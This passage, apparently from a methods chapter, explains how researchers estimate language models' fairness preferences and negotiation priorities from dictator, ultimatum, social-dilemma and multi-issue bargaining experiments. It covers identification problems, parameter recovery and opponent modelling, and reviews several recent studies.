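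The researcher also needs to know whether the agent noticed the change and believed it. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), people rated their concern about others tracking their contributions at 4.03 on average when others could identify them and 1.82 when they were anonymous, so the manipulation had worked. With a language model, the researcher can ask after the choice who will see the division. An agent that answers "nobody" may have read the prompt correctly without believing it, because whoever is running the experiment can see its choice. Equal splits in the private condition are therefore evidence about how the agent behaves when told its choice is private, which may differ from how it behaves when it believes nobody will look.

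## Estimating preferences and errors together

A real agent seldom matches a table of predictions exactly. As dictator, an agent with a β of 0.6 should share equally every time, but a language model might share equally 13 times out of 20 and keep more for itself the other seven. It may have a weak preference for equal shares, or a strong one that it acts on carelessly. Economists handle this with structural estimation, in which they write one formula for what the agent values and another for how it makes mistakes, then find the parameters of both that best fit the choices.

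### From utilities to probabilities

Suppose a dictator chooses between 5 for each player and 8 for itself with 2 for the other, written (5, 5) and (8, 2). Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the equal split is worth 5 and the unequal one 8 − 6β. A flawless dictator with a β above 0.5 always picks the equal split. The logit choice rule replaces that certainty with a probability:

P(equal split) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × d))

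Here *d* is the utility of the equal split minus the utility of the other option, and λ is choice precision, or how reliably the agent picks the option it values most. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random, and at high λ it almost always picks the better option. The more utility a mistake would lose, the less often the agent makes it. When β = 0.6, *d* is also 0.6, so an agent with λ = 1 picks the equal split with probability 0.646. When there are more than two options, each one's probability is proportional to e^(λ × utility).

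The next step is to write the likelihood, which is the probability that the two formulas together assign to all the observed choices. For 13 equal splits and 7 unequal ones, it is 0.646¹³ × 0.354⁷, about 2.5 times the likelihood for an agent that chooses at random. Fitting the model means finding the β and λ that maximize the likelihood.

If the other player can refuse, the researcher first multiplies the utility of each offer by the agent's estimate of the chance that it will be accepted, as Bellemare and colleagues did.

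### Two dictators that look the same

The 13 equal splits are not enough to estimate both β and λ. An agent with a β of 0.6 and a precision of 1 picks the equal split over (8, 2) with probability 0.646, and so does an agent with a β of 0.7 and a precision of 0.5. The second agent cares more about equality but acts on that preference less reliably. Other divisions of the same sum don't distinguish the two agents either.

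| Choice | β = 0.6, precision 1 | β = 0.7, precision 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) or (6, 4) | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| (5, 5) or (8, 2) | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| (5, 5) or (10, 0) | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| (5, 5) or (8, 4) | 0.354 | 0.475 |

*Probability of choosing the equal split.*

When the sum is fixed, each unit the dictator gives the other player changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1, as long as the dictator stays ahead. The logit rule multiplies that by λ, so the choices depend only on λ(2β − 1), which is 0.2 for both agents. A larger sum doesn't help tell them apart, because it leaves this product unchanged. The last row separates the two agents because (8, 4) adds up to 12 instead of 10, so the dictator can gain 3 while the other player loses only 1.

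Adding divisions that leave the dictator with less than the other player introduces a third unknown, α, the weight on having less. Choices among these divisions depend only on λ(1 + 2α), so the researcher now has two products from which to estimate three unknowns. If α is 1 for the first agent and 2.5 for the second, the two still behave identically whenever they divide a fixed sum.

### A fixed sum in practice

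*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, fitted this kind of model to dictator games played by ten open-weight language models. Each language model, as dictator, named the share of a pot it would give away. If the other player refused, the dictator kept the whole pot, so refusal could never hurt the dictator. Most of the language models often gave about half. The paper reports that nearly all the language models disliked inequality more strongly than people do.

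Their estimates are in logarithms and use α for the weight on having more, which Fehr and Schmidt call β. In ordinary numbers and Fehr and Schmidt's notation, Microsoft's Phi 4 has a β of 1.48, an α of 1.82 and a noise scale (1 divided by precision) of 0.31. Eight of the nine models with estimates have a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible.

Because every choice divided a fixed pot, the formula as printed can't separate the three numbers. A β of 0.90, an α of 0.44 and a noise scale of 0.127 would give Phi 4's offers the same probabilities. Software will still return one value for each, but those values may depend on where its search starts. Repeated runs that all start from the same place can also produce small standard errors.

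It is more certain that the models' β is above the human average than how far above it is. Offers that cluster around half require a β above 0.5, whatever the precision, and the human average that Cook and colleagues cite is about 0.42. They also take the small estimated noise as evidence that the models' behaviour fits the formula well. That argument is weaker, because the data do not determine the amount of noise.

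Google's Gemma 3 gave nothing in every game, so its choices don't yield a best estimate. Any β below 0.5 would produce them if the precision were high enough, and raising the precision always improves the fit. Cook and colleagues infer that Gemma 3 has little aversion to inequality, but its choices show only that β is below 0.5. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimated a β of about 0.54 for a Gemma model from its ultimatum offers. The two studies may have used different versions of Gemma, but we would also expect this gap if a selfish model offered more to avoid refusal.

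Phi 4 presents the opposite problem. It explained an offer of 40 per cent partly by saying that people commonly accept offers of that size. That would be a reason to make the offer in an ultimatum game, but in this game Phi 4 would have kept everything if the other player refused. The fitted formula assumes that the model expects acceptance and gives money away only because it dislikes inequality, so it would count this confusion as concern for the other player.

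How much a model gave also depended on the prompt's wording. Mistral Small 3.1 gave away about 1 per cent when it advised the dictator, about 16 per cent when the prompt addressed it as the dictator, and about 44 per cent when the prompt described the game in the third person and asked it to take that role. Fitting one set of weights to all three versions counts the effect of the wording as noise. Cook and colleagues also found that models tended to keep more when the division was presented as a currency exchange or when their internal activations were altered. Personas had less effect. In a separate job-search task, where a model decides when to stop looking and accept an offer, the choices were less consistent with a stable preference.

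### Recovering a known answer

A parameter recovery test can reveal such problems before the researcher queries a language model. The researcher invents an agent with known values, simulates its choices in the planned games, and fits the statistical model to those choices. If the estimates don't roughly match the known values, the researcher can't trust the fit on real choices either.

Take an invented agent with a β of 0.6 and a precision of 1, facing only divisions of 10. Software might return those values, or 0.7 and 0.5, or any other pair with the same product. More choices do not help. Adding the choice between (5, 5) and (8, 4) solves the problem. Let *L*₁ be the logarithm of the odds of an equal split against (8, 2), and *L*₂ the same for (8, 4). Then

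λ = (2L₁ − 3L₂) / 3  and  β = (L₁ − L₂) / (2λ)

Suppose the agent faces each choice 100 times and picks the equal split 65 times against (8, 2) and 35 times against (8, 4). The formulas then give a precision of 1.03 and a β of 0.60. Over many such simulations, the estimates would typically be off by about 0.03 for β and 0.25 for precision. The researcher therefore knows in advance that 100 choices of each kind are enough to measure β well but leave precision fairly uncertain.

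The test should cover a range of values, including those that are hard to estimate. Most designs cannot recover the preferences of an agent that always chooses the same option, as Gemma 3 did. Generating choices from a different formula, such as one for an agent that repeats "half", can also show which preferences the fit wrongly reports.

Recovery shows that the method works if the agent follows the assumed formula. Held-out prediction tests whether a real agent does so. The researcher fits the model to some choices and predicts others, preferably in situations that differ from those used for fitting. For the choice between (5, 5) and (9, 5), the agent with a β of 0.6 and a precision of 1 takes the equal split 17 per cent of the time, while the agent with a β of 0.7 and a precision of 0.5 takes it 35 per cent of the time. Both fit the fixed-sum choices perfectly, so a held-out set of more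 fixed-sum choices would not have revealed the difference.

### Adding the other player's errors

In bargaining, an agent has to allow for the other side's mistakes as well as its own. A quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, describes players who all make errors in their choices and correctly anticipate how often the others will err.

Suppose a selfish responder in an ultimatum game over 10 has a precision of 0.5. It gains *s* by accepting an offer of *s* and nothing by refusing, so under the logit rule it accepts an offer of 1 with probability 0.62, an offer of 2 with probability 0.73 and an offer of 3 with probability 0.82. Offering 1 then earns the proposer 5.6 on average, offering 2 earns 5.8, and offering 3 earns 5.7. A selfish proposer that chose perfectly would offer 2. If it also has a precision of 0.5, it spreads its choices over all possible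 offers and offers 3.1 on average, although neither player cares about fairness.

This equilibrium assumes that each side knows how often the other errs, so Manski's objection to rational expectations applies to it. A researcher who has measured the agent's beliefs can use those instead of this assumption.

Inverse game theory infers what players want from what they do, whereas game theory normally predicts what they do from what they want. It resembles inverse reinforcement learning. As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe it, the basic form of inverse reinforcement learning treats the observed behaviour as the best possible way to pursue an unknown reward. In a game, the best action also depends on what the other players will do, so the researcher needs a model of their behaviour too.

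### Training known preferences into a model

Unlike an invented agent, a language model may not always follow the formula. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) came close to running a recovery test on a language model in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They trained two versions of GPT-4o on choices calculated from known preferences, had the models play games, and estimated the models' preferences from the results.

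One version learned from a purely selfish agent. The other learned from a "moral" agent that gave half its weight to its own expected payoff and half to universalisation, meaning what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy. Each version trained on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, with payoffs that varied between examples. In most of the examples, the target agent's best choice differed from that of agents with other preferences, so the examples worked like discriminating conditions.

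Lu and colleagues then ran 50 sessions of 18 games with each version. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a simple ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, the proposer could split 100 points equally or offer a fixed smaller share, and a refusal left each player with 10 points. The researchers also recorded each version's predictions of how the other player would act, and used these predictions in the fitted model. In the table, κ is the weight on universalisation.

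| Weight | Selfish version: trained | Selfish version: estimated | Moral version: trained | Moral version: estimated | Untrained GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (having less) | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| β (having more) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| κ (universalisation) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The estimates recovered α, and the moral version's κ came fairly close to its target. But the moral version also appeared to dislike being ahead, and the selfish version appeared to have some of both motives. The standard errors are mostly about 0.01 to 0.04, so chance can't explain such large gaps between the estimates and their targets.

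Training seems to have been part of the problem. When the proposer offered 15 points, the selfish version refused every time, though refusing left it with only 10. It also always cooperated as first mover in the prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues note that this was often the wrong choice given its stated beliefs, and suggest that the training examples contained too many cases in which a selfish first mover should cooperate.

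The estimation may have failed as well. If an agent expects others to act as it does, its ordinary expected payoff equals what it would earn if everybody followed its strategy, so κ has no effect on its choices. Lu and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the selfish version's κ. Generating choices directly from the selfish formula in the same 18 games would help separate estimation problems from training problems. If the estimates were then zero, the fault would lie mainly with the training.

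Some of the untrained model's individual choices are more convincing evidence of its preferences than the fitted numbers. In one prisoner's dilemma, a second mover who saw the first player cooperate could take 90 and leave the other player 10, or cooperate so that each got 45. GPT-4o cooperated 90 per cent of the time. Because it moved last, the other player could not refuse or retaliate, and under Fehr and Schmidt's formula the choice requires a β above 0.56. Its equal splits in the ultimatum game are weaker evidence. A selfish proposer with GPT-4o's average stated beliefs would have preferred the unequal offer in only three of the six versions, and would have gained less than 3 points by making it.

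*LLM economicus?* (2024) also found, using ultimatum games, that language models put more weight on having more and less weight on having less than people do. But GPT-4o is now old, and even the small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini behaved very differently from it in Lu and colleagues' games. They almost never cooperated, except when they accepted ultimatum offers.

Lu and colleagues call their estimates "pseudo-true values", meaning the numbers that make the assumed formula fit best, and say they don't claim to have found what GPT-4o really prefers.

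### The Preference-Behavior Model

Abels and colleagues went further in an October 2026 paper by separating several kinds of error. Their Preference-Behavior Model estimates an agent's preferences and its habits of choice at the same time. They tested it on three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) in three social dilemmas, which are games where what is best for one player can be bad for the group. None of the three is a bargaining game, because no player can propose a division or veto one.

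In each game, the language model and a scripted partner played one to five rounds. Both received 10 tokens per round and chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, players contributed tokens to a shared project. Each token returned between 0.525 and 0.975 to the contributor and a separate amount in the same range to the partner, so contributing always cost the contributor something.
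- In the collective-risk game, players who together contributed less than a threshold risked losing some or all of the tokens they had kept.
- In the common-pool game, players drew on a shared stock that could regrow or collapse. The more they both took, the less each unit of effort earned.

The choices also changed an environmental score, which appeared in the prompt but never added to anyone's earnings. Abels and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for each game, varying the payoffs, the number of rounds and the players' starting positions. They ran 100 of these ten times each, to measure how consistent the models were, and the other 400 once.

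The prompt also specified exactly how the language model's partner would play. For example, one partner always contributed the same amount, and another copied the model's previous choice. This deals with the problem of unknown beliefs much as telling a proposer which offers the responder will accept does, provided that the model understands and believes the rule.

The utility formula combines the agent's own earnings *X*, the partner's earnings *Y* and the environmental score *E*:

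U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − q|X − Y| + eE] / 10

The weight on money is *m*, and *a* is the share of that weight placed on the partner's earnings. The agent values only its own money when *a* is zero, and both players' money equally when *a* is one half. The weight on inequality is *q*, which is negative if the agent likes unequal outcomes. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt, Abels and colleagues use the same inequality weight whether the agent is ahead or behind. The weight on the environment is *e*.

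They require *m*, *e* and the size of *q* to add up to 1. Otherwise, doubling all three weights and halving the precision would leave every choice unchanged in any game. This convention settles the units, but it doesn't solve the fixed-sum problem, where the weights themselves trade off against precision. Separating them requires choices with different totals, which the scenarios also provided.

Five further parameters describe how the agent chooses: its precision, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, its tendency to repeat its last choice, and how often it picks at random. A low contribution could come from caring little about the partner, ignoring later rounds or discounting them. To keep track of these possibilities, Abels and colleagues used Bayesian estimation. This method starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible parameter values,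 and updates it with the likelihood. Their prior favours good planning and precise choice unless the data suggest otherwise.

### Menus and games

Abels and colleagues also measured the models' preferences without any strategic interaction, using what economists call preference elicitation. They used 15 instruments, ten established and five new, in which the model chose from menus. In some, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient, and in others it traded tokens for an environmental benefit.

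Without a persona, the two methods disagreed sharply. In the menus, all three models gave the other person's money about as much weight as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In every game, they gave the partner close to zero weight and the environment less weight than in the menus. The inequality weight was near zero in both settings.

Poor planning can't be the whole explanation. Abels and colleagues used the preferences estimated from the menus to predict what the models would do in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted.

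One possible reason is that the models placed little value on being generous to a partner that looked like a computer program. The games also required the models to weigh several goals at once. A version with the same payoffs but a clearly human beneficiary would help show whether the type of partner mattered. Until then, researchers shouldn't assume that an agent's choices from simple menus predict how it will bargain.

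### Personas as targets

Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas to test whether the estimates respond to priorities the researchers set. One persona cared only about its own money, another only about the environment, and another equally about both players' money and about equality. The researchers could state the intended weights in advance for all but one persona, which was indifferent to everything.

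| Setting | Correlation between intended and estimated weights | Estimated *e* for the purely environmental persona (intended: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.879 |
| Collective-risk game | 0.92 | 0.985 |
| Common-pool game | 0.87 | 0.423 |
| Menus | 0.83 | 0.945 |

The correlations are high partly because many of the personas were extreme. The estimates distinguished an agent told to care only about itself from one told to care only about its partner, but intermediate weights were harder to tell apart. In the games, the estimates averaged 0.47 for personas with an intended money weight of one third and 0.48 for those with an intended weight of one half. The intended weights for these personas are also less certain, because the prompts described them in words. A prompt to balance two concerns, for example, doesn't specify a weight of exactly one half for each.

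The purely environmental persona shows how much an estimate can depend on the game. An analyst who saw only the collective-risk game would conclude that the agent cared about almost nothing but the environment, while one who saw only the common-pool game would conclude that it cared more about other things. The model may have followed the persona less closely in the common-pool game, or its choices there may have revealed less about its values. For instance, when the shared stock was full and regrew quickly, players could take several units without lowering it, so those choices did not harm the environment.

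When an estimate doesn't match the preferences a persona was meant to produce, either the agent didn't adopt the persona or the method measured its preferences badly. A recovery test, which fits the model to simulated choices with known weights, would help tell these apart, but Abels and colleagues do not report one. They acknowledge that estimating preferences and errors together may not separate them uniquely.

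### Predicting held-out choices and other games

Predictions on held-out scenarios give some evidence that the differences between intended and estimated weights are real. Abels and colleagues fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest, keeping all repetitions of a scenario on the same side of the split. The full model predicted better than one that fixed the weights at their intended values and estimated only the five habits of choice, which suggests that the agents departed from their instructions in consistent ways. It also predicted better than one that estimated the weights but assumed near-perfect planning and choice, which suggests that allowing for errors improves predictions.

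A harder test is to fit the model in one game and predict choices in another. Abels and colleagues kept all the estimates fixed and recalculated the value of each action under the new rules. They compared the predictions with those of a benchmark that used the persona's intended weights and assumed that the agent followed them almost perfectly.

The transferred model correctly predicted the agent's choice at least as often as the benchmark in most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk game. It did slightly worse when predicting Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and when predicting Muse's choices in the public goods game from its choices in the common-pool game. The collective-risk game was the best source for predicting the other two, perhaps because it shares features with both. Contributing immediately lowers a player's own payoff, as in the public goods game,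 and can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool game.

The transferred model also gave the observed choices a higher probability than the benchmark did in every comparison. This is less impressive because the benchmark gives almost no probability to anything except its single best action, so it scores very poorly whenever the agent does something else. Predictions of the players' earnings and the environmental score were more mixed. Every transfer from the collective-risk game improved them, but every transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game made them worse.

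The habits of choice were transferred along with the preferences, so these results do not establish that preferences alone carry over. An agent that tends to repeat itself in one game may do so in the next, whatever it values. Transferring only the preference weights and re-estimating the habits in the new game, then doing the reverse, would show how much each contributes. The transfer scores also average over agents with personas, and each agent had the same persona in both games. Some of the success may therefore come from models following the same instructions consistently, which is little evidence of what they value without instructions.

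Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so different phrasing might change the estimates. They also note that an agent facing an unknown or adaptive partner would need its own model of expectations, and bargaining nearly always involves such a partner. To adapt the method, a researcher could fit the model to ultimatum offers together with the agent's stated chances of acceptance, including divisions with different totals. The researcher could then use the model to predict what the same agent gives when the responder can no longer refuse. If the agent's instructions and settings stayed the same, the model would predict gifts that were too large if its estimate of the agent's fairness actually reflected fear of refusal.

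## Reading preferences from longer negotiations

The games that Abels and colleagues used reduce each round to a single number. AI agents that buy and sell usually exchange several offers and messages and settle several issues at once, such as price, delivery and warranty. This gives a researcher more evidence, because each new offer shows what the agent gave up and what it kept. But an agent's concessions depend not only on its priorities but also on what it thinks the other side wants, whether it is bluffing and how well it bargains.

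In most experiments, the researchers also choose the agent's priorities by giving it a private list of what each possible term is worth and telling it to get the best deal it can. An analyst who works out those priorities from the offers has recovered the objective the researchers assigned. Concern for the other side would have to show in some other way, such as the agent giving away value when it didn't need to.

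### Inferring priorities from offers

Opponent modelling means inferring what the other side wants from the way it bargains. Designers of negotiating software developed it to help their programs find better deals. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2016) surveys the methods and the ways to measure their success. A researcher can apply the same methods to a finished transcript.

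Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, assume that an offer's value to the agent is a weighted sum over the issues:

U = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here *e* is how good the offer is for the agent on one issue, from 0 to 1, and *w* is that issue's weight. The weights add up to 1. To keep the problem manageable, the method considers only the possible rankings of the issues and gives each rank a fixed weight. With two issues, the more important one gets a weight of two thirds and the other gets one third.

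The analyst sees the offers but not what they are worth to the agent, so the method also needs a concession rule. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the agent opens with its favourite deal and then gives up value at a known pace, so that its offer in round *t* is worth about 1 − 0.05*t* to it. The probability of an offer under a given ranking is then proportional to

exp(−(U − (1 − 0.05t))² / 2σ²)

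where *U* is the offer's value under that ranking and σ is how far the agent may stray from the rule. After each offer, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every ranking.

Suppose a supplier negotiates over price, from 80 to 100 dollars a unit, and delivery time, from 20 to 40 days. It prefers a high price and slow delivery, so it opens with 100 dollars and 40 days. In its next four offers, it keeps the price at 100 dollars and shortens delivery by three days each time.

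| Offer | Delivery | Value if price matters more to the supplier | Value if delivery matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 days | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 34 days | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 31 days | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 28 days | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The concession rule predicts offers worth 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, which is exactly what they are worth if price matters more. With σ at 0.1, the four offers favour that ranking by more than 40 to 1. But if the analyst assumes that the supplier concedes twice as fast, the predicted values are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and the same offers favour the opposite ranking by the same odds.

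The analyst does not need to know exactly how fast the supplier concedes, as long as the pace is steady and the supplier concedes on both issues. Suppose the supplier later keeps delivery fixed and cuts the price by 1.50 dollars a round. Three days of delivery are 15 per cent of the delivery range, and 1.50 dollars is 7.5 per cent of the price range. If both steps reduce the supplier's utility equally, price has twice the weight of delivery. If the supplier cut the price by 6 dollars a round instead, delivery would have twice the weight of price.

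Language models don't always concede steadily. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer, played by the old model GPT-4o mini, that offered 480 dollars, dropped to 475 and then 450, and later returned to 480. A concession rule would have to treat the lower offers as errors or as changes of mind. Chang and Fujita also argue, in *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, that most methods fail with many kinds of opponent because they make strong assumptions about how an opponent concedes.

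Messages can add to the evidence. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to pick out statements of preference from the other parties' messages. Their method treats the chance that a party stresses an issue as equal to that issue's weight. So if the supplier writes that price is what matters, this doubles the odds that price has the larger weight.

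Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a six-party negotiation over a sports facility, running each method 500 times. The mean squared error of one party's estimates of the others' scores was 159 with offers and messages, 189 with offers alone, and 163 when GPT-4.1 simply guessed the scores. For the mayor, one of the five opponents, offers alone gave the smallest error. The method assumes that messages are broadly truthful, and they name bluffing as a limitation. It also treats an offer and its accompanying message as independent evidence, so if both are misleading, it counts the same deception twice.

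### Two reasons to give way on delivery first

Even an analyst who knows the supplier's pace could misread its concessions. The supplier may have offered faster delivery because it cares little about delivery time, or because it expects the buyer to pay more for speed.

Suppose the supplier is choosing its last offer, and a refusal ends the talks and is worth nothing to it. The fast package costs 100 dollars and arrives in 28 days. The cheap package costs 88 dollars and arrives in 40 days. A supplier that cares more about price values the fast package at 0.80 and the cheap one at 0.60. For a supplier that cares more about delivery, these values are reversed. The table shows each value multiplied by the chance of acceptance that the supplier expects.

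| What the supplier believes about the buyer | Chance of acceptance (fast, cheap) | Supplier cares more about price (fast, cheap) | Supplier cares more about delivery (fast, cheap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs the parts urgently | 0.9, 0.3 | **0.72**, 0.18 | **0.54**, 0.24 |
| It would accept either package equally readily | 0.5, 0.5 | **0.40**, 0.30 | 0.30, **0.40** |
| Its warehouse is full | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.24, **0.54** | 0.18, **0.72** |

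*The better offer is in bold.*

A supplier that believes the buyer is in a hurry offers the fast package whatever its own priorities are, and one that believes the buyer's warehouse is full likewise always offers the cheap package. The two kinds of supplier make different offers only in the middle row. More generally, they differ only when the fast package's chance of acceptance is between three quarters and four thirds of the cheap package's. A researcher should therefore tell the agent that the buyer is about equally likely to accept either package, then ask what it expects, to check that it believes this.

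A supplier might also speed up delivery because it wants to help a buyer in a hurry. To test for this, the researcher can tell the supplier that the buyer is in a hurry but has already agreed to accept any terms within the permitted ranges. A selfish supplier then goes back to 100 dollars and 40 days, but one that cares enough about the buyer still delivers sooner.

Bluffing needs a different check. A supplier that cares little about delivery may insist on 40 days at first so that it can ask for something in return when it gives way later. A researcher using the concession rule would mistake this for a high weight on delivery. To avoid this, the researcher can let the agent choose between two final packages that the buyer must accept, since the agent then gains nothing by bluffing.

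### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) varied what agents knew about each other in a simulated car purchase with ten terms, including price, model, delivery and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly drawn weights for these terms. In some conditions, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice on using it for their own gain. Qwen3-235B played both sides in 100 negotiations per condition. The table gives average utility on a scale where 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

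| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but the information did not appear to help the seller.

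The buyer's gain is also less certain than it looks. The averages can't be counting failed negotiations as zeros, because the standard errors are too small. More negotiations failed when only the seller was informed, so leaving out the zeros affects the comparison. If each failure counts as 0, the buyer averages about 0.56 with or without an informed seller, while the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31. The evidence for the buyer's gain is stronger in a replication with DeepSeek-R1, where failures were about equally common in the two conditions and the buyer still gained 0.070.

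The agents did take in the information. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs about the other side from the agents' reasoning text. By the middle of the negotiation, over 70 per cent of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller were correct. The reasoning text may not reflect what drove an agent's offers, but this accuracy makes ignorance an unlikely explanation.

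To see how agents used these beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the agent's previous one on two measures. Concession is the sum of the agent's moves in the direction it believed the other side wanted, and own gain is the average move in the agent's own favour across its top priorities. A skilled trader should score above zero on both at once, but when these agents made concessions, their own gain was usually around zero or negative.

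The own-gain measure can miss good trades because it counts all top priorities equally. Suppose the supplier in the earlier example shortens delivery from 40 to 28 days in return for raising the price from 90 to 100 dollars. It loses 60 per cent of the delivery range and gains 50 per cent of the price range, so its own gain is −0.05. But if price has two thirds of the weight, the trade raises its utility by 0.13.

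The final deals are stronger evidence of poor trading. When the two sides wanted different options on a term such as model or warranty, the buyer got its way in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or the interior got almost the same price as those that didn't, with an average difference of less than 1,000 dollars. The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much the agents cared about price. In a camera negotiation, Oh and colleagues found a similar effect. When the seller opened at 550 dollars, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid 445 on average, compared with 432 after an opening price of 520.

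The sellers may have been accommodating because of their prompt rather than out of kindness to customers. Both sides had instructions to treat making a deal as important, to seriously consider reasonable offers, and not to give things away for nothing. Sellers that made free concessions were therefore following one part of their instructions better than another. DeepSeek-R1 was accommodating in both roles, but Qwen3-235B tended to resist the other side's wishes when it was the buyer, even though buyers had the same instructions. This suggests that Qwen3-235B has learned how sellers usually treat customers, not that it is generous to everyone. A researcher could check this by swapping the labels "buyer" and "seller" while keeping each side's payoffs.

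Cosentino and colleagues also made agents write down a trade before each offer, naming something to give and something to demand in return. This did not make informed agents' deals more efficient, and failures rose from 13 to 20 per cent. Information on its own did improve efficiency, so the agents used it to some extent, though not reliably to their own advantage. Newer models may do better. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built from business-school negotiation scenarios, reports MBA-level performance from frontier agents.

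### Agreements that miss the trades

A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The next table lists nine possible deals between the supplier and a buyer, with each side's points out of 12 and the supplier's points first. The supplier puts two thirds of its weight on price, and the buyer puts two thirds on fast delivery.

| | 40 days | 30 days | 20 days |
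|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 12–0 | 10–4 | 8–8 |
| 90 dollars | 8–2 | 6–6 | 4–10 |
| 80 dollars | 4–4 | 2–8 | 0–12 |

If the buyer and seller meet halfway on both price and delivery time, they get 6 points each. If the buyer pays the full price in return for the fastest delivery, they get 8 each. Both deals split the points evenly, so an even split can't show that either side cares about fairness. They may have settled on 6–6 only because neither side found the better trade.

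In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents miss such trades. They wrote 40 scenarios about job offers and supply contracts. Each scenario had five issues with five possible levels per issue, which made 3,125 possible deals, and the researchers calculated how much each deal was worth to both sides. One issue in each scenario was compatible, meaning that both sides wanted the same level. Agents from two model families, which the paper doesn't name, negotiated in 160 pairs.

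The pairs reached agreement 96.2 per cent of the time, in about six turns on average. Only one of the 154 deals (0.7 per cent) was Pareto optimal. The table compares the deals with an average over all the packages that both sides would have accepted.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Share of the possible joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
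| Missed the best level on the compatible issue | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The agents lost slightly less value than random deals would have, but were no better at finding Pareto-optimal deals or at noticing a shared interest. Pareto optimality is a strict test, since a deal fails it even if the best alternative is only slightly better. The result on the compatible issue is more informative, because both sides wanted the same level and neither had to give up anything to get it. An agent that cared only about itself would have wanted that level, and so would one that cared about the other side, so missing it can't be evidence of either motive. Deception explains little of the lost value. Pairs told to be honest about their priorities lost 19.5 per cent of the value, and pairs allowed to mislead lost 21.6 per cent.

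Li and colleagues then gave the finished transcripts to a language model and asked what each negotiator wanted. Reading from the other negotiator's position, it named the top priority correctly 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In another test, the reader was an outsider with its own private points table. It was right 66.6 per cent of the time when that table matched the negotiator's, but only 51.6 per cent when the table was reversed, although the transcript was identical. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone made a difference of only 5.3 percentage points.

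An agent that reads its own priorities into the other side's words may offer what it would like to receive. It may seem selfish when its interests conflict with the other side's and considerate when they coincide. However, the same model answered all of these questions, so other models may read transcripts differently.

### Similar scores from different behaviour

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built programs in a trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and 1 dollar. Players took turns proposing swaps of one colour for another, with nine proposals in all. The 216 human players, recruited online, were paid the increase in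 their chips' value. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the programs played from the same starting positions, each only against others of the same type.

With three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the highest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. An analyst who looked only at these totals would have missed how different their offers were. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, and other players often refused. GPT-4o often gave more chips than it asked for, sometimes at a loss to itself, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted.

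The people may have been trying to be fair, as some said afterwards, but trading equal numbers of chips doesn't mean equal gains. Suppose two players both value green chips at 50 cents, but one values blue chips at 20 cents and the other at 55. If the first gives the second a blue chip for a green one, the first gains 30 cents and the second only 5. Players didn't know each other's values, so they couldn't be confident of splitting the gains equally. Swapping one for one is also an easy rule, and players reported no more effort in games with four colours than with two.

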